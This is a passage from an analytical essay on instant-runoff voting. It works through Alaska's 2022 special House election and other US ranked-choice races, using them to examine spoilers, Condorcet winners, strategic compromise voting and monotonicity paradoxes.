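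Neither problem affects close to 8,408 votes. Robinette, a data scientist who campaigns for a different counting rule, counted the same record and reported 87,889 votes for Begich and 79,449 for Peltola in AllSides. His totals differ from the table's by 30 votes for Begich and two for Peltola.

Horowitz (2026) made a more demanding check in *Counting by the Book*, writing Alaska's counting rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proving that the program elects exactly the candidates those rules allow. The 192,289 ballots in the special election's record contain only 691 different patterns of marks. Horowitz counted the ballots under a close reading of the statute and under the only combination of rules tested that matched every official round-by-round total from Alaska's IRV elections of 2022 and 2024.

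The two versions differed on 29 ballots in the special election, all of which ranked the same candidate more than once. Suppose a voter marks Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. To match the official totals, Horowitz had to treat the second and third marks as blanks. Alaska ignores any rankings after two blanks in a row, so the vote would not transfer to Palin when Begich is eliminated. Under the statutory reading, it would. The choice changes the final margin by seven votes but not the winner or the order of elimination.

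### What the ballots can't settle

The larger doubts are about how people would have voted in a race between only Begich and Peltola. On 56,309 ballots, 30 per cent of the total, the voter ranked only one of the three candidates. Of these, only the 21,272 ballots that ranked Palin matter for this contest, because the rest ranked either Begich or Peltola.

If all 21,272 had chosen between Begich and Peltola, Peltola would have needed 70 per cent of them to overtake Begich. Among the Palin voters who did choose, 90 per cent preferred Begich. People who stop at one name may well differ from those who carry on, but it is easier to believe that many of them disliked both candidates than that they preferred Peltola by more than two to one. Mantell (2022), in *73% of Alaska Voters Ranked Multiple Candidates in Special U.S. House Election*, reported for FairVote that in a poll for a group that supports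 Alaska's system, 75 per cent of voters who ranked one candidate said they did so because they liked only that one.

Begich's lead is more vulnerable from the other direction. If 8,409 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin and then Begich had stopped at Palin, Peltola would have beaten Begich by one vote and become the Condorcet winner. McCune and colleagues give a round figure of about 8,500. As with the short ballots in the 100-voter race, the official count would not have changed, but the ballots would no longer have shown Palin to be a spoiler. That much extra truncation is plausible, since Palin spent the campaign telling her supporters not to rank and, according to Mantell, ranked nobody else on her own ballot. About a third of her voters also ranked only her, and the evidence that she spoiled the election depends on the rest having ranked a second candidate.

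Turnout raises a similar problem. Some of Palin's voters turned out because she was running and might have stayed home otherwise. If a quarter of her voters who ranked Begich second had stayed home, and everyone else had voted as before, his lead over Peltola would have disappeared.

The campaign would also have been different without Palin. She and Begich attacked each other all summer, and one Begich radio advertisement said she had "quit" as governor "to be a celebrity", according to The Independent's *Sarah Palin’s Republican rival in Alaska special election*. Begich would have escaped her attacks but would presumably have drawn more of Peltola's, and nobody can say which would have mattered more. A late July poll by Alaska Survey Research had Begich ahead of Peltola by 55 to 45 if Palin was eliminated first, and Peltola ahead of Palin by 51 to 49 if Begich was. Both results agree with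 the ballots, though the people polled, like the voters, were answering with Palin in the race.

Voters might also have ranked differently under another counting rule, as McCune and colleagues note. Peltola's supporters could rank Begich second in August without any risk to her. Under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, they would have had a motive to leave him off, because their rankings put him ahead of Palin. But 37,600 of those 47,407 voters would have had to leave him off for Palin to overtake him.

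So the inference about Begich and Palin is about as safe as such inferences get. The one about Begich and Peltola is probably right, but less certain, and Palin was a spoiler only if it holds.

Both sides have overstated their majorities. Clelland fairly criticises advocates' frequent promise that IRV produces a majority winner, noting that Peltola's final 91,266 votes were only 48.4 per cent of the first-round ballots. Begich's 87,859 votes against Peltola were also short of a majority, at 46.6 per cent of the same ballots. Robinette wrote that Alaskans "strongly preferred" Begich, by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, but those percentages leave out everyone who ranked only Palin. More voters ranked Begich above Peltola than the reverse, but the ballots do not show a majority of all voters behind either of them.

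### How each side read the result

Officials ran the last round on 31 August. No one outside the elections office could see how Palin's and Peltola's voters had ranked the other candidates until eight days later, so the first explanations relied only on first choices and Begich's transfers.

Rob Richie, the president of FairVote, stressed those transfers in the group's *Statement on Alaska’s Ranked Choice Voting Results* (2022). He said that more Alaskans had put a Republican first than a Democrat, but only half of Begich's voters ranked Palin second, and nearly 30 per cent ranked Peltola. He credited Peltola's positive campaign and called the contest a "unicorn" election, a one-off vote for a seat that had not been open for 49 years.

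FairVote's *Results and analysis from Alaska's first RCV election*, also published before the ballots were released, describes Peltola's support as both "deep" and "broad". The ballots support "deep", since 40 per cent of voters ranked her first. "Broad" is harder to defend, because she had the fewest second choices of the three candidates, with 19,119 against Palin's 31,698 and Begich's 81,456.

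FairVote also suggested that Palin's attacks on ranking made Begich's supporters less willing to rank her second, which is possible. But Begich's supporters were the most likely of the three groups to rank another candidate, and more than a third of those who did chose Peltola over Palin. Their choices seem to reflect dislike of Palin more than reluctance to rank.

Republicans blamed the voting system. Palin called it "crazy, convoluted, confusing" and said it had "effectively disenfranchised 60% of Alaska voters", the Peninsula Clarion reported. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas complained in a tweet that 60 per cent of Alaskans had voted for a Republican but a Democrat had won. PolitiFact's *How Tom Cotton misleads about ranked choice voting* counted the tweet among critics' attempts to use Peltola's win to misrepresent the new voting method.

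The two Republicans, Palin and Begich, had 112,783 first choices between them, 59.8 per cent of the total, but only 61,102 of those voters ranked both of them above Peltola. Another 32,562 ranked one Republican and nobody else, and 19,119 ranked Peltola second. Alaska is a doubtful case under Hutchinson's definition of a spoiler, which requires a majority bloc to split its votes, because voters who ranked both Republicans above Peltola cast only 32 per cent of all ballots.

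Palin accused Begich of costing Republicans the seat, saying in a statement carried by The Independent that "negative Nick played his role perfectly". The complaint would have been stronger coming from Begich, since more voters preferred him to Peltola than the reverse. Palin lost to Peltola one-to-one in the final round, which Begich did not reach.

Mediaite's *Sarah Palin’s Republican Opponent Blames Her for Dems Flipping House Seat* quotes Begich's conclusion from the count that "a vote for Sarah Palin is in reality a vote for Mary Peltola". This is literally wrong, since a Palin ballot counted against Peltola in the last round, but it is close to the truth as a description of what happened to the 34,049. Begich said it about a week before the ballots came out. The official rounds had shown only that Palin lost to Peltola, so he had to rely on polls for his claim that he would have won.

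FairVote examined the full record the day after its release, and Mantell's report on it begins by noting that 73 per cent of voters had ranked at least two candidates. In it, Richie accepted most of what the head-to-head totals imply. "You don't win when you finish last," he said, but Begich "would be well-positioned to defeat her in a head-to-head race".

The cast vote record appeared on 8 September 2022, three days after the deadline to withdraw from the November election for the next full term, so neither Republican could use its figures to decide whether to drop out. Palin, Begich and Peltola were all on the ballot again. On the day of the deadline, Palin and Begich each urged the other to drop out, and both stayed in, according to KTOO's *Palin, Begich both stay in general-election House race after special-election loss* (2022).

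## When ranking a favourite first backfires

A small share of the Palin voters whose second choice was Begich could have elected him in August by ranking him first. Theorists call this compromise voting, which means ranking a more electable candidate above one's true favourite to keep out a worse one. Nader supporters in Florida who voted for Gore in 2000 did the same under plurality voting.

Advocates of IRV often tell voters that they can stop doing this. The MIT Election Lab, in an explainer updated in June 2026, quotes FairVote's promise that IRV "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote", and comments that such claims may be overstated. The promise rests on a property called later-no-harm, which means that adding a second choice to a ballot can't hurt the first. IRV has this property because officials don't look at the second name until the first candidate is out. Lieberman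 and Jones (2026) point out in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* that without it voters have a clear reason to leave names off. But a first-place vote for the favourite can still hurt the second choice, as it did in Alaska.

### Favourite betrayal

*Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (Small, 2018) defines a test for this problem, the favourite betrayal criterion. A voting method fails if there is any situation in which a voter can get a better result only by listing someone else ahead of a sincere favourite. It passes if the voter could always do just as well with some ballot that keeps the favourite on top.

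Ranking a favourite first can backfire under IRV, as the 100-voter race shows. Left won with 41 first choices to Right's 34 and Centre's 25, and Right voters' lower rankings made no difference. If five of the 34 Right voters had ranked Centre first, Centre would have led Right by 30 to 29, Right would have been eliminated, and Centre, whom Right voters preferred to Left, would have won by 59 to 41.

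Strictly, the criterion concerns one voter acting alone. Suppose the first choices had been 41 for Left, 30 for Right and 29 for Centre. By ranking Centre first, a single Right voter could then elect Centre, their second choice, instead of Left, their last. They couldn't do this with any ballot that ranked Right first.

Multi-seat elections can have the same weakness. Lieberman and Jones tested six kinds of multiwinner rule, including the single transferable vote (the multi-seat counterpart of IRV), and all six failed the favourite betrayal test. Some single-seat rules pass, and according to Small, most of these do so by letting voters rank another candidate equal to their favourite.

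### What no ranked rule can avoid

Favourite betrayal is one kind of strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system in which chance plays no role can rule out strategic voting entirely. Mark Satterthwaite published his version in 1975, and the result is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the exact conditions. Take a rule that always picks a single winner from three or more candidates, and let voters hold any preferences whatever. Then at least one of the following is true:

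- The rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.
- Some candidate can't win whatever the ballots.
- The rule is manipulable, meaning that on some set of ballots at least one voter gets a better result by misreporting their preferences.

With three or more candidates, every ranked voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking unless it lets one voter dictate the result or bars a candidate from winning, and nobody would accept either. With only two candidates, majority vote avoids this problem because nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

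The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that a voter can sometimes gain by ranking candidates dishonestly. The dishonest ballot need not move the favourite out of first place. Under a different rule, it might keep the favourite on top and push a strong rival to the bottom. The theorem also doesn't show how often such opportunities arise. It is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants a perfect rule, but a poor defence of IRV, because under some other rules putting a favourite first never backfires, though those rules have drawbacks of their own.

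Theorists have found ways around the theorem. If every voter ranks the candidates by distance on a left–right line, electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to misreport. IRV can still reward misreporting under this restriction. The 100-voter race satisfies it, and Right's voters still gain by putting Centre first. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice would also remove any reason to misreport, but few people would want to choose a member of Congress by lottery.

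The difficulty of calculating how to manipulate IRV comes from the number of candidates. Conitzer and Walsh report a 1991 proof by Bartholdi and Orlin that IRV is "NP-hard" to manipulate, even for one voter who knows all the other ballots. In practice this means that no known method can quickly solve every large case. But three candidates allow only six complete rankings, and four allow 24, so a voter who knew the other ballots could try them all. Alaska never puts more than four named candidates on a general election ballot, so its elections are protected from manipulation because nobody knows the other ballots in advance, not because the calculation is hard.

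### How many Palin voters it would have taken

The ballot table for August 2022 gives an exact threshold. Let *x* be the number of Palin–Begich–Peltola voters who put Begich first and Palin second. Begich's first-round total rises to 53,810 + *x* and Palin's falls to 58,973 − *x*, so Begich moves ahead when

53,810 + *x* > 58,973 − *x*,

which means 2*x* > 5,163. The smallest whole number that works is 2,582, or 7.6 per cent of the 34,049 people who voted this way. Each switch closes the gap by two votes, because it takes one from Palin and gives one to Begich.

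Palin is then eliminated, and Begich beats Peltola by 8,408 votes, their head-to-head margin. That margin is the same for every value of *x* because all 34,049 ballots already ranked Begich above Peltola. Even if all 34,049 had switched, Palin would still have finished last in the first round, with 24,924 votes to Begich's 87,859 and Peltola's 75,799.

Graham-Squire and McCune, in their survey of American elections, call this a compromise voting failure, meaning an election that a losing candidate would have won if some voters who preferred that candidate to the winner had ranked the candidate first. They think Alaska's special election is the only one in their data where voters might have worked this out beforehand. There were only three candidates, Palin was a nationally known and polarising figure, and Peltola was a moderate. Palin's supporters could probably have guessed that she would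 lose to Peltola in the final round.

That seems fair, but they would also have had to guess that Begich would win one, and that he and Palin were close enough for switching to matter. The late July poll supported the first guess. But Palin had led Begich comfortably in the June primary, so a Palin voter might reasonably have thought he couldn't catch her.

A more basic objection is that no individual could have changed the result. Palin was 5,163 votes ahead of Begich, and one voter switching from her to him would have cut the lead to 5,161. Small accepts that individuals rarely have much reason to vote insincerely, but points out that campaigners and activists have to decide what to advise whole groups of like-minded voters. If a message had persuaded one in thirteen of these voters, Begich would have won.

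### One voter's decision

A voter can still ask which ballot is better in the unlikely case that it makes a difference. For example, a voter might prefer Favourite to Compromise and Compromise to Worst, when Worst is certain to reach the final and Favourite and Compromise are competing for the other place.

Suppose a win for Favourite is worth 1 to this voter, a win for Worst is worth 0, and a win for Compromise is worth *v*, a number between 0 and 1. If *v* is 0.5, the voter would be just as happy with a certain win for Compromise as with a coin toss between Favourite and Worst.

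If Favourite reaches the final, the voter's expected result is Favourite's chance of beating Worst. If Compromise gets there, it is *v* times Compromise's chance of beating Worst. So the voter should put Compromise first if

*v* × (Compromise's chance of winning the final) > (Favourite's chance of winning the final).

The rule leaves out the odds that one ballot settles who reaches the final. Those odds are tiny in a statewide race, but they multiply both sides equally, so they affect how much the decision matters without changing which ballot is better. The voter also gives up nothing in the final, because the ballot ranks both Favourite and Compromise above Worst and counts for whichever of them is there.

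Alaska's July poll had Palin two points behind Peltola in a final and Begich ten points ahead. As a rough estimate, suppose that errors in such a lead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points. Palin then had about a 40 per cent chance of beating Peltola, and Begich about 89 per cent. For a Palin voter who valued Begich at 0.6, with Palin at 1 and Peltola at 0, ranking Begich first was worth 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.53, against 0.40 for ranking Palin first. For a voter who valued Begich at 0.3, it was worth only 0.27, so ranking Palin first was better. Compromising was the better choice for Palin supporters who valued Begich above about 0.45.

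A Begich supporter with the same poll would have reached the opposite conclusion. Palin was that voter's compromise, with a 40 per cent chance of winning if she reached the final, while Begich had an 89 per cent chance. Since *v* is below 1, ranking Palin first could never be the better choice. In general, a voter should consider compromising only if the favourite is the weaker finalist, and by enough to outweigh the preference. JOP Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, in which the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki summarise their research, gives the extreme case, where only the compromise candidate has any chance in the final. The right-hand side is then zero, and any voter who prefers the compromise to the worst candidate should switch.

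More precisely, the chances should be those that apply *if* Favourite and Compromise are level, because the ballot matters only then. In Alaska, this would have made Begich look a little stronger, since drawing level with Palin would have meant doing better than he had in the polls.

### Close races the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that Worst is safe. If the voter isn't sure of that, other close contests matter too, and some of them favour an honest ballot:

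| Close contest | What changes if the voter puts Compromise first | Better first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite and Compromise, for a place in the final | Compromise faces Worst instead of Favourite facing Worst | Depends on the rule above |
| Favourite and Worst, for a place in the final | Compromise faces Worst instead of Favourite | Favourite |
| Compromise and Worst, for a place in the final | Favourite faces Compromise instead of Worst | Depends on how Favourite would do against each |
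| Favourite and Compromise, in the final | Compromise gains the vote that Favourite loses | Favourite |
| Worst and either of the others, in the final | Nothing | No difference |

The second row shows the main danger of compromising. If Favourite and Worst are tied, a ballot with Favourite first can eliminate Worst, and a compromise vote gives up that chance.

In the third row, Favourite is safe and Compromise might replace Worst as the other finalist. That replacement helps a voter whose favourite would lose to Worst, because Favourite or Compromise will then win. It hurts a voter whose favourite would beat Worst but lose to Compromise.

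Swapping the top two names on a ballot changes the gap between Favourite and Compromise by two votes, and the gap between either of them and any other candidate by one. If all the ties are equally likely, those between Favourite and Compromise therefore count twice as much as the others.

*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz, 2025) gives a formula for the chance that one ballot changes the winner, with any number of candidates. The formula adds up the probabilities over every possible order of elimination, of which there are 24 with four candidates and 120 with five. Baltz separates direct pivotality, where ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, from indirect pivotality, where ranking one candidate makes a different one win. Plurality voting has only the direct kind, since a vote for one candidate can't elect another.

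Baltz illustrates the difference with the four candidates from Alaska's November 2022 House race and deliberately unrealistic numbers. The fourth candidate is Chris Bye, who loses every tie, while Palin wins every tie:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich | Bye | Palin | Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin | Peltola | Begich | Bye |
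| 120,000 | Peltola | Bye | Begich | Palin |

With only these ballots, Bye ties with Begich for last place and is eliminated. Begich then ties with Palin at 60,000 and is eliminated, and Palin ties with Peltola at 120,000 and wins. Now add one voter who ranks Bye, then Begich, then Palin, and leaves Peltola off. Begich is eliminated first, and Bye rises to 60,001, one more than Palin. Palin is eliminated, her ballots pass to Peltola, and Peltola wins easily. The extra voter's honest ballot has changed the winner from Palin, their third choice, to Peltola, their last.

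Putting Begich first wouldn't have helped, because Begich would then have eliminated Palin in the same way. The voter needed to rank Palin, their third choice, first or stay at home. In a real electorate, nobody could predict this. In the 2022 preprint of the paper, Baltz attributes the complexity to IRV itself, since even listing the events in which one ballot matters takes an expression almost as long as the formula.

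### When too many voters compromise

In Alaska, once enough Palin voters had switched, extra switches would have done no harm because Begich was the Condorcet winner. Extra switches can backfire when the compromise candidate would lose to the likely winner head to head, as an election in Pierce County, Washington, shows.

The county used IRV to elect its executive in 2008. Graham-Squire and McCune report that when three candidates remained, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy had 92,208 and Goings had 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. Of Bunney's voters, 27,661 had ranked Goings second and McCarthy last or not at all.

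Suppose some of these voters had put Goings first instead. Goings could not beat McCarthy one to one. Even with all 27,661 of their votes, Goings would have had 105,078 to McCarthy's 119,583. Goings could beat Bunney, though, so Bunney's voters needed to get McCarthy out while keeping their own candidate in the race:

| Voters who switch from Bunney to Goings | First out of the three | Final | Winner |
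| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 14,790 | Goings | Bunney and McCarthy | McCarthy |
| 14,792 to 26,481 | McCarthy | Bunney and Goings | Goings |
| 26,483 or more | Bunney | Goings and McCarthy | McCarthy |

At 14,791 and at 26,482, two candidates tie for last. (The ballot table in the same paper gives Goings ten more first choices than the text does, which would lower the first limit by ten.)

Between 54 and 95 per cent of this group had to switch. Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that any real group of voters would manage this. They would need to foresee that Bunney would lose the final and that the gap between Goings and McCarthy was smaller than the gap between McCarthy and Bunney, and then avoid persuading too many of the group to switch.

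The switch also would not have corrected any obvious injustice, because a successful compromise would have taken the seat from McCarthy, the Condorcet winner. In Alaska, a successful compromise would have given the seat to the Condorcet winner. Both elections count as compromise voting failures under Graham-Squire and McCune's definition, but only Alaska's involved a centre squeeze.

Compromising has drawbacks for everyone else even when it works. Conitzer and Walsh list several for strategic voting in general. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than the rest. The published totals no longer show how popular each candidate was, which makes it harder to judge who should run next time. A well-liked candidate can also lose only because people wrongly believe that candidate is hopeless. They also cite theorists who don't think supporters of democracy should worry about any of this.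 Plurality voters who abandon a hopeless third candidate may, after all, elect the same person as a runoff with honest votes would have.

### Winning by staying at home

The same 5,163-vote gap between Palin and Begich produces stranger results, including the no-show paradox, in which a group of voters would have got a better result by not voting.

If between 5,164 and 8,407 of the 34,049 Palin–Begich–Peltola voters had stayed at home, Begich would have won, and these voters would have got their second choice instead of their third. Palin would have fallen behind Begich if she had lost more than 5,163 votes. Begich would then have faced Peltola, whom he led by 8,408 votes head to head, and each absence would have reduced that lead by one.

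Leaving Begich off their ballots wouldn't have had this effect, because officials never counted those second choices. The voters would have had to leave the whole contest blank. Definitions of the paradox differ, and the field has no standard vocabulary for it, according to *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024). That paper's definition requires the abstaining voters to have ranked the winner last, as these voters did.

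Staying at home is plainly a worse tactic than compromising, because it takes twice as many people and stops working if too many join in. Graham-Squire and McCune call manipulating an election in this way "an absurd strategy". But the paradox can occur without any strategy. A drive to turn out Palin's supporters in August could have lost Republicans the seat by bringing in voters who much preferred Begich to Peltola.

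### Losing by gaining votes

IRV is also not monotonic, which means that moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, can make that candidate lose.

In their analysis of the Alaska election, Graham-Squire and McCune imagine that 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had come to like Peltola best and ranked her first, with Palin second. Palin would have dropped to 52,973 votes, behind Begich's 53,810. Peltola would then have faced Begich in the final and lost by 85,451 votes to 87,859, so gaining those 6,000 supporters would have made her lose the seat.

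The calculation is the same as the one for staying at home. If *z* voters who ranked only Palin instead rank Peltola first, Palin is eliminated when *z* is at least 5,164, and Begich then wins when *z* is at most 8,407. Peltola could have gained even more first choices and still lost, because 3,652 of Palin's voters had already ranked Peltola above Begich. If they had ranked Peltola first, Palin would have lost another 3,652 votes, but Peltola would have gained nothing against Begich in the final round.

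The paradox depends on which voters switch. If Peltola had won over Palin voters who ranked Begich second, each would have cut Begich's lead over her in the final round by two votes. Once 5,164 of them had switched, Palin would have been eliminated and Peltola would have led Begich by 1,920 votes, so campaigning for these voters would not have made her lose.

One table covers the three ways in which Palin's voters could have elected Begich:

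| What Palin's voters do | Palin's lead over Begich, per voter | Begich's lead over Peltola, per voter | Numbers that elect Begich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palin–Begich–Peltola voters put Begich first | Down 2 | No change | 2,582 to 34,049 |
| Palin–Begich–Peltola voters stay at home | Down 1 | Down 1 | 5,164 to 8,407 |
| Palin-only voters put Peltola first | Down 1 | Down 1 | 5,164 to 8,407 |

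All three work by eliminating Palin before Begich. In the imagined election with 6,000 more Peltola voters, Begich still beats each rival one to one, and he wins, so it is a little misleading to describe the monotonicity failure as Peltola losing an election she deserved to win. The odd result is the real one, where Peltola won because Palin finished second. Graham-Squire and McCune think these paradoxes "become offensive only in hindsight". That is probably right about how people vote, but it is less reassuring for a candidate deciding whom to persuade.

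### Ranking a weak rival first

Voters can also exploit the order of elimination on purpose. In a pushover vote, a voter ranks a weak rival first so that their favourite faces this rival in the final round instead of a stronger one.

In the November 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick lost, but he would have won if 40 of the voters who ranked him first and Pecolia Manigo second had swapped the two. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* gives the first choices as 10,015 for Resnick, 8,227 for Mike Hutchinson and 8,190 for Manigo. Manigo was eliminated, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. The 40 swaps would have put Manigo ahead of Hutchinson, so Resnick would have faced her in the final instead. He would have won that final, since the ballots as cast favoured him over Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753.

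The paper gives 598 as the most ballots that could change in this way, but the correct maximum is 299, because each swap takes a vote from Resnick and gives one to Manigo, cutting Resnick's lead of 599 by two. The tactic needs at least 38 swaps. With 300 or more, Manigo wins, which these voters still preferred to a Hutchinson win. They had little to lose, but they would have had to foresee a 37-vote gap among more than 26,000 ballots.

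The election shows both sorts of monotonicity failure. Resnick, who lost, could have won by being ranked lower on some ballots, and Hutchinson, who won, could have lost by being ranked higher. For example, if 2,000 voters who ranked Resnick first and Hutchinson second had put Hutchinson first, Resnick would have been eliminated and Hutchinson would have lost the final round to Manigo by 48 votes.

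Pushover voting is riskier under IRV than in a runoff held on two days. With two election days, supporters can vote for a weak rival in the first round and return to their favourite in the second. Under IRV they cast only one ballot, so if the weak rival reaches the final, their ballot counts for that rival against their favourite. Even in two-day runoffs, there is little evidence of pushover voting. *Majority runoff elections* (2015) cites survey research by Blais on the 2002 French presidential election, which found strategic voting but no pushover voting.

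In Alaska's August election, Peltola's supporters had no reason to try this, since Palin reached the final without their help. But if exactly 2,582 of Palin's voters had compromised by ranking Begich first, Begich would have had 56,392 votes and Palin 56,391. Two Peltola supporters could then have put Palin back in the final by ranking her first, and Peltola would have won, as she did in the actual election.

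But if too many Peltola supporters had done this, she would have lost. She beat Palin by 5,240 votes, and each pushover vote would have cut that margin by two. With 2,619 of them she would still have won by two votes, with 2,620 the final round would have been a tie, and with any more Palin would have won. Most of the people casting those ballots would then have got their worst result, since 47,407 of Peltola's 75,799 supporters ranked Begich second and Palin last.

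Palin's voters could also have beaten the tactic by compromising in greater numbers. Each extra compromise widens Begich's lead over Palin by two votes, so Peltola's supporters would have needed two more pushover votes to cancel it. If 3,892 Palin voters, about one in nine, had compromised, Peltola's supporters would have needed at least 2,621 pushover votes even to tie Palin with Begich for second place. That many pushover votes would have given Palin enough votes to win the final round.

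## How often it has happened in real elections

To find out whether Alaska's special election was unusual for IRV, Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from as many single-seat American IRV elections from 2004 to 2022 as they could, and searched them for the failures seen in Alaska. They excluded elections in which a candidate won a first-round majority, because these failures can't occur there.

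### The 182 elections

That left 182 elections in 24 cities, counties and states. Most were for local offices such as mayor or councillor, and two-thirds came from New York City, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland.

A computer can easily find a defeated Condorcet winner by comparing each pair of candidates, but finding spoilers takes more work. The program removed each losing candidate in turn and recounted the ballots, then tried removing groups of losers. In large fields it tried only groups of two, because there were too many larger groups to check. The 35 candidates for mayor of Minneapolis in 2013, for example, could be grouped in billions of ways. When more than twelve candidates ran, the program also ran the count until ten remained and searched for spoilers among those.

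Strategic failures are harder still to detect. Mathematicians know of no test that settles whether a set of ballots allows one, except in three-candidate races where every voter ranks all the candidates. The program therefore altered ballots in ways likely to change the order of elimination and checked whether the winner changed. It could have missed some cases, although it had already found 21 undocumented ones in Scottish elections.

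Only eight of the 182 elections had any of these failures. In the table, "upward" marks a monotonicity failure that could have cost the winner the seat, and "downward" marks one that could have elected a loser.

| Election | Condorcet winner lost | Spoiler | Upward | Downward | No-show | Compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
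| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Berkeley council, District 2, 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 3, 2017 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 7, 2020 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | No such candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
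| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Rate, per cent | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

One sentence in the paper gives six compromise cases, but the elections the paper describes add up to seven. The total is also seven in the summary that McCune and Graham-Squire wrote for the website ProMarket, and the 3.8 per cent figure is based on seven.

The compromise rate overstates the problem. In four of the seven elections, including Pierce County's, a successful compromise would have taken the seat from the Condorcet winner. In Berkeley, for example, 130 voters could have elected Armstrong-Temple by ranking her first, though Davila, who won, would have beaten her head to head. Under a stricter definition, a compromise must still work when everybody who prefers the compromise candidate to the winner joins in. Only Burlington, Alaska and Ward 2 meet that definition, and they are also the three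 elections with spoilers.

San Francisco's downward failure is even more marginal. Engardio lost the final round to Melgar, but could have won if some of his supporters had ranked Nguyen first and him second, which would have eliminated Melgar. Based on the ballots, this would have worked only if between 798 and 802 supporters had done so. With fewer, Melgar would have survived or tied for last, and with more, Engardio would no longer have beaten Nguyen.

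The table may be missing some spoilers. In 72 of the 182 elections, the local limit on rankings kept voters from ranking every candidate. If a ballot has only three lines, a voter who would have ranked a squeezed candidate fourth adds nothing to that candidate's head-to-head totals. Voters who had already compromised by ranking a less-preferred candidate first would also hide a squeeze, because the published ballots would show that candidate as their first choice.

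Three cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 182 elections were a random sample of IRV elections, the true spoiler rate could be between about 0.3 and 5 per cent. Graham-Squire and McCune cite earlier work that redrew ballots at random from real elections and also found few spoilers, which is some evidence that the low count was not luck.

### Burlington, 2009

The mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, is the closest parallel to Alaska's. Slatky (2010), in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, written for FairVote, calls Burlington a three-party city, where the Progressive Party had become the equal of the Democrats and Republicans. The main candidates were Bob Kiss, the Progressive mayor; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. With only these three left, the ballots were:

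| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiss | Montroll | Wright | 2,043 |
| Kiss | Wright | Montroll | 371 |
| Kiss | – | – | 568 |
| Montroll | Kiss | Wright | 1,332 |
| Montroll | Wright | Kiss | 767 |
| Montroll | – | – | 455 |
| Wright | Kiss | Montroll | 495 |
| Wright | Montroll | Kiss | 1,513 |
| Wright | – | – | 1,289 |

Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. After Montroll was eliminated, 1,332 of his ballots transferred to Kiss and 767 to Wright, so Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064.

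Montroll would have beaten either of them:

| Contest | Winner | Loser | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montroll v Kiss | Montroll 4,067 | Kiss 3,477 | 590 |
| Montroll v Wright | Montroll 4,597 | Wright 3,668 | 929 |
| Kiss v Wright | Kiss 4,314 | Wright 4,064 | 250 |

Montroll was therefore a squeezed Condorcet winner, and Wright was the spoiler. If Wright is removed from every ballot, 1,513 of his votes go to Montroll and 495 to Kiss, and Montroll wins.

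Wright led on first choices, so a plurality count of these three would have elected him even though he was the Condorcet loser. IRV avoided that result but did not elect the Condorcet winner.

The 1,513 voters who ranked Wright, then Montroll, then Kiss got their last choice, just as the Palin–Begich–Peltola voters did in Alaska. Wright was 743 votes ahead of Montroll, so 372 of these voters could have elected Montroll by ranking him first. That is about one in four, compared with one in thirteen in Alaska. Staying home would not have helped, because dropping Wright below Montroll would have taken 744 absences, which would have erased Montroll's 590-vote head-to-head lead over Kiss.

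Kiss could have lost by gaining support. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if 750 of Wright's voters (450 who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second) had put Kiss first, Wright would have been eliminated by seven votes. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 140 votes.

The ballots are fairly strong evidence that more voters preferred Montroll to Kiss. The 1,289 voters who ranked only Wright would have had to favour Kiss by almost three to one to reverse that result. Wright voters who did express a preference between the two favoured Montroll by three to one.

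Burlington repealed IRV after this election. Graham-Squire and McCune cite the repeal as evidence that one failure can have large consequences even if failures are very rare. The city had returned to ranked ballots by 2023. Fox and Bruyns (2025) used data from its elections that year to test points-based counting rules in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*.

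### Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021

The spoiled election in Minneapolis was the council race that Robin Worlobah won, in which Worlobah, Yusra Arab and Cam Gordon each beat one rival and lost to the other. These are the ballots for the three of them:

| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arab | Gordon | Worlobah | 908 |
| Arab | Worlobah | Gordon | 756 |
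| Arab | – | – | 1,572 |
| Gordon | Arab | Worlobah | 801 |
| Gordon | Worlobah | Arab | 1,177 |
| Gordon | – | – | 822 |
| Worlobah | Arab | Gordon | 1,088 |
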